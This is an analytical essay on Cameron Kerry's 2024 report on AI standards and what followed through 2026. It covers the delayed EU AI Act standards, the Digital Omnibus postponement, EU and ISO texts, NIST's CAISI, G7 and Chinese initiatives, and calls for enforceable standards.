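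Kerry replies that governments should decide what is forbidden, such as discrimination, and standards should provide ways to test for it. He argues that standards bodies are open to many participants, and that their procedures filter out abuse and let them revise texts faster than legislators can revise laws. As evidence that standards bodies can handle social questions, he cites the IEEE's early work on AI ethics and the Asilomar AI principles of 2017, although the latter came from a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is not a standards body.

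What to forbid is harder to separate from how to test for it than this reply implies. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the requirements, and the CV-screening tool selects exactly those 80 people. Comparing error rates shows no bias, because the tool made no errors, but comparing selection rates shows that women were selected at only 60% of the rate for men. If a law bans discrimination without choosing between these tests, a committee that writes one of them into a standard partly decides what the law means.

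The committee's membership therefore matters, and Kerry expects companies to remain the largest group even if others join. He recognises that most non-profits lack the time and expertise to take part, so he wants standards bodies to collect and present their views. But those bodies get much of their income from members and from selling standards, and it is unclear how strongly they would argue for a position that their main participants opposed. Public funding for independent experts from consumer groups and trade unions would address this problem more directly. The EU already funds some such organisations, but Kerry looks mainly to foundations to fund civil society's participation.

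Technology companies have an interest in this debate, and some fund CEPS and were funding Brookings in 2021. Kerry's 2024 report names only one Brookings donor, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that would help run the grant programme he wants Congress to fund. The report says that no donation influenced its findings. Tax credits and limits on the Commission's powers would suit large technology companies, but naming the interests behind each committee might not. The funding matters most for his claims about how well standards bodies work, because these rely heavily on interviews with unnamed participants in those bodies.

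## April 2024 to December 2026: what became of the recommendations

When Kerry published his report in March 2024, CEN and CENELEC had 13 months left to deliver the standards the Commission had requested for the AI Act. They missed the deadline, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Europe took longer, as Kerry had wanted, but it has mostly written its own standards instead of relying on international ones. Results on FCAI's other recommendations were mixed, and there is little evidence that FCAI caused the changes it had wanted.

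### Why the European standards were late

The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, according to European Parliament Research. CEN and CENELEC missed that date too. The deadline was unrealistic, since late in the year even the draft on quality management was still at public enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote.

The delay was partly because the Commission made its first request more than a year before the Act became law, so the experts were working from a text that was still changing. The request that matched the final Act came only after the first deadline had passed.

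Hundreds of the experts also argued heatedly with each other over working methods, governance and participation rules, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. Smith thinks these arguments reflected a real conflict between finishing in time for August 2026 and getting the technical content right.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. A draft that passes its enquiry vote can now go straight to publication, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. Normally, national bodies vote again after the drafters address the comments. Skipping that vote saves time but removes a chance to reject a bad text, and Kerry's case for standards bodies depends partly on such checks.

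EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard for the Act to be finished. It covers one article of the Act, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it declares that the standard "changes everything". The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October 2026. On 21 October, ten weeks before the target date, the other standards for high-risk AI were still in development. They included the risk management standard, which CEN-CENELEC, in *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, had expected to follow EN 18286 into public enquiry "soon".

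### Postponing the high-risk duties

ETUC reported that in late 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start only once standards and other support were available. Firms would not have had to comply without guidance, but the date the rules took effect would have depended partly on how quickly a private committee worked.

Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the duties for uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

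Missing standards were only one reason for the delay. The preamble to the Omnibus also mentions late guidance and delays in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act. Legislators might have moved the date even if JTC 21 had finished the standards on time.

The postponement also widens an exemption for products already on sale. A vendor that puts a CV-screening tool on the market before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Vendors now have 16 more months to release such tools, though they update AI software so often that the exemption may not last long for any one tool.

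The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized firms set up a simplified quality management system, which the Act had allowed only for companies with fewer than ten employees.

The missed deadlines also gave the Commission grounds to adopt common specifications of its own. It had not done so by July 2026, when the Omnibus listed them among the delayed measures. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission has been drafting guidelines in case the standards are not ready by 2027. Kerry wanted this restraint, but guidelines do not give companies that follow them the presumption of conformity that common specifications would.

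### European texts or international ones

SC 42 and JTC 21 have been working on many of the same subjects. The table compares some of their texts, using the July 2026 lists from Portail Qualité.

| Subject | SC 42 (international) | JTC 21 (European) |
|---|---|---|
| Management systems | ISO/IEC 42001, published | EN 18286, published |
| Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259 series, published | prEN 18284, draft |
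| Bias | ISO/IEC TS 12791, published | prEN 18283, draft |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792, published | prEN 18229-2, draft |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105, draft | prEN 18229-3, draft |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970, draft | prEN 18229-1, draft |

Portail Qualité lists 17 of JTC 21's 35 unfinished projects, and none of the 17 has the "EN ISO/IEC" number of an adopted international standard. Even on logging, where the two committees have cooperated most closely, JTC 21 has its own draft. A European standard with a separate number can still borrow methods from an international one, but a firm must check both documents, which is the duplication that FCAI hoped to avoid.

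Only two months after Kerry's report, the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Act, signalled that the management systems standard ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the law, according to Smith.

Kerry proposed judging success by published standards that several jurisdictions can adopt. EN 18286 does poorly on this test because its purpose is to help firms comply with one EU law. BSI also publishes it in Britain, but advertises it as a way to enter EU markets.

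*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants in FCAI's April 2026 dialogue thought European standards could still become the shared ones if companies elsewhere follow them. They also pointed out that organisations outside the EU have little influence over how these standards are written. A Canadian or Japanese firm might then have to follow a text that its own national standards body had no vote on.

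### Access to standards and their drafting

In March 2024, Kerry asked standards bodies to let the public read important AI standards for free. That same month, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, after the Commission had refused to give them four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The court held that such standards are part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in releasing them.

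ISO and IEC sued the Commission in late 2024 over its release of standards containing their text. The dispute complicates Kerry's plan because ISO and IEC may lose sales of an international standard if European adoption makes it free to read.

The public also has trouble seeing how committees write the standards. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about how the Commission ensures that CEN and CENELEC work openly and inclusively. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* sets out the complaint. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), cited the court's ruling in an April 2026 letter asking whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency during drafting.

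The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case details published with the European Commission's reply (2026). But she asked the Commission to get more transparency from the standards bodies, a request announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Kerry had made a similar request directly to the standards bodies.

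### NIST's new role and the value of standards

Kerry wanted a stronger NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the centre's prominent work is testing models, although its new name puts standards first. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

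Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA run the arrangement, and NIST is only consulted. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call this a relegation in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* and say it is unclear whether the arrangement will connect to CAISI's testing.

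The order does not change NIST's part in ISO committees, but it could still affect standards indirectly. The government will use a classified process to decide which models are covered, and standards committees cannot easily learn from classified work.

NIST has made more progress on a gap Kerry identified in 2024, the lack of an agreed way to measure whether standards succeed. Its outside advisers had recommended work on this in February 2024, a month before his report. NIST later commissioned a paper from Julia Lane, an emerita professor at New York University. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) finds that there is still no formal or shared way to measure how standards affect innovation and trust.

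Lane proposes tracing a standard from the resources that go into it, through the published text and its use, to the final goal. An evaluator would then estimate how much of any improvement the standard caused. For a standard on bias in hiring software, the output is publication, an outcome would be vendors testing their tools in the prescribed way, and the goal might be that fewer qualified women are rejected. A fair comparison is hard to find because, if the most careful vendors adopt the standard first, their tools may look better than others for reasons unrelated to the standard.

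Kerry's test of success doesn't cover most of this. Lane's would better measure whether standards help people, but she offers it as a starting point for discussion and warns that full evaluations can be expensive. Studies that use existing data would cost less than randomised trials.

### Cooperation between governments

Kerry had presented the TTC's work on terms and risk as a template for the G7. The council's ministers met in Belgium in April 2024, their last meeting under President Biden. Tanner and colleagues do not include the TTC in their list of the main AI meetings of summer 2026.

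The G7's Hiroshima process, which produced the 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, has lasted longer. It now has a voluntary framework for developers to report how they manage risks. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, around a meeting of its digital ministers, but its leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted in June. These reports make companies' practices easier to compare, but they are less useful than a shared test method because two companies can report honestly on tests that measure different things.

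China has meanwhile been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. This resembles the split between Chinese and Western groups that Kerry and colleagues feared in 2021. But Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and there is no sign yet that it will write standards. At FCAI's dialogue that month, speakers noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and they saw it as more about appearances than commitments.

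A smaller Chinese project is closer to standards work. At the ITU's AI summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and benchmarks for evaluating AI models. Exovera found China's influence on standards to be strongest at the ITU.

FCAI's speakers also warned that the United States and China may split over standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. The published summary does not identify which technical questions might divide them. Companies are already setting some of the rules themselves, such as the Model Context Protocol, which governs how a model connects to outside tools. The 2021 report predicted that popular products would become standards in this way. In April 2026, some FCAI participants complained that such private efforts were opaque. Governments may therefore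 find it hard to judge a protocol before much of the industry depends on it.

### What FCAI discussed instead

FCAI spent less time on technical standards after Kerry's report. The last dialogue mainly about them was in June 2023, according to Brookings' list. In 2024 it held two discussions of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. In 2025 it turned to the Hiroshima reporting framework, countries' efforts to control their own AI systems, and the electricity and water that data centres use.

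Participants discussed standards again in April 2026, when they considered *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report that followed up FCAI's 2025 call for a distributed network of AI institutions. It sorts laws, principles, standards and other policy instruments into layers, and counts 15 layers in 2025, up from eight in 2020. It calls instruments that others can build on "anchors" and instruments that connect to them "hooks". The Hiroshima framework, for instance, is an anchor for risk management work and a hook when it connects to the AI Act's transparency duties. *Decoding AI Governance* argues that governance can stay coherent if its parts are well connected, even if countries never adopt the same rules.

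According to one account given at the dialogue, standards follow regulation and show how to carry it out, and assurance and certification then check the result. Participants suggested mapping national rules to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the G7 code, so that firms could see how far complying with one satisfies the others. Europe's experience suggests that such mappings will also expose gaps, as the mapping between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act did.

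One participant wanted to reserve the word "interoperability" for technical systems and the meaning of the data they exchange. For laws, the goal should be compatibility, which lets countries keep different policies. Two countries could use the same format for a CV-screening tool's logs, for example, while setting different limits on unequal selection rates. This aim is more modest than shared standards for everything, and it better fits what has happened since 2024.

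The participants did not settle whether standards should include human rights requirements. One argued that standards work across borders because they are not political, and others replied that standards bodies cannot ignore human rights and constitutional commitments. Kerry had faced the same disagreement two years earlier.

At the July dialogue, some participants counted JTC 21's first standard among the summer's "wins". Participants broadly agreed that more independent evaluators and more data from AI systems in use were needed. Such data would also help standards committees, since the 2021 report recommended that they wait for evidence before writing rules on governance.

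### Wheeler's case for enforceable standards

AI companies have also been asking for standards. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, responded in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), which he wrote separately from FCAI.

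Wheeler would accept the offer only if governments and civil society take part alongside the companies and the results are enforceable. He also wants the standards to cover how companies behave in the market, including whether they give smaller developers access to computing power. He argues that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem of conflicting national rules but give governments only the appearance of oversight.

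Kerry also wants more groups to take part, but he defends voluntary standards and would leave binding decisions to legislators. Wheeler writes that without enforcement a standard is "only a suggestion". This is too simple, because a voluntary standard can have real force when a binding law backs it, as under the AI Act. But Wheeler has a point about countries without such a law, where a company can often ignore a standard unless a customer insists on it.

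Hassabis bases his proposal on two systems from finance. Countries that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's rules on money laundering risk being blacklisted, and national regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Both systems depend on governments that are willing to use their powers. Hassabis wants the United States to lead the new body, but the American executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, so the country would have to change course before it could enforce standards in that way.
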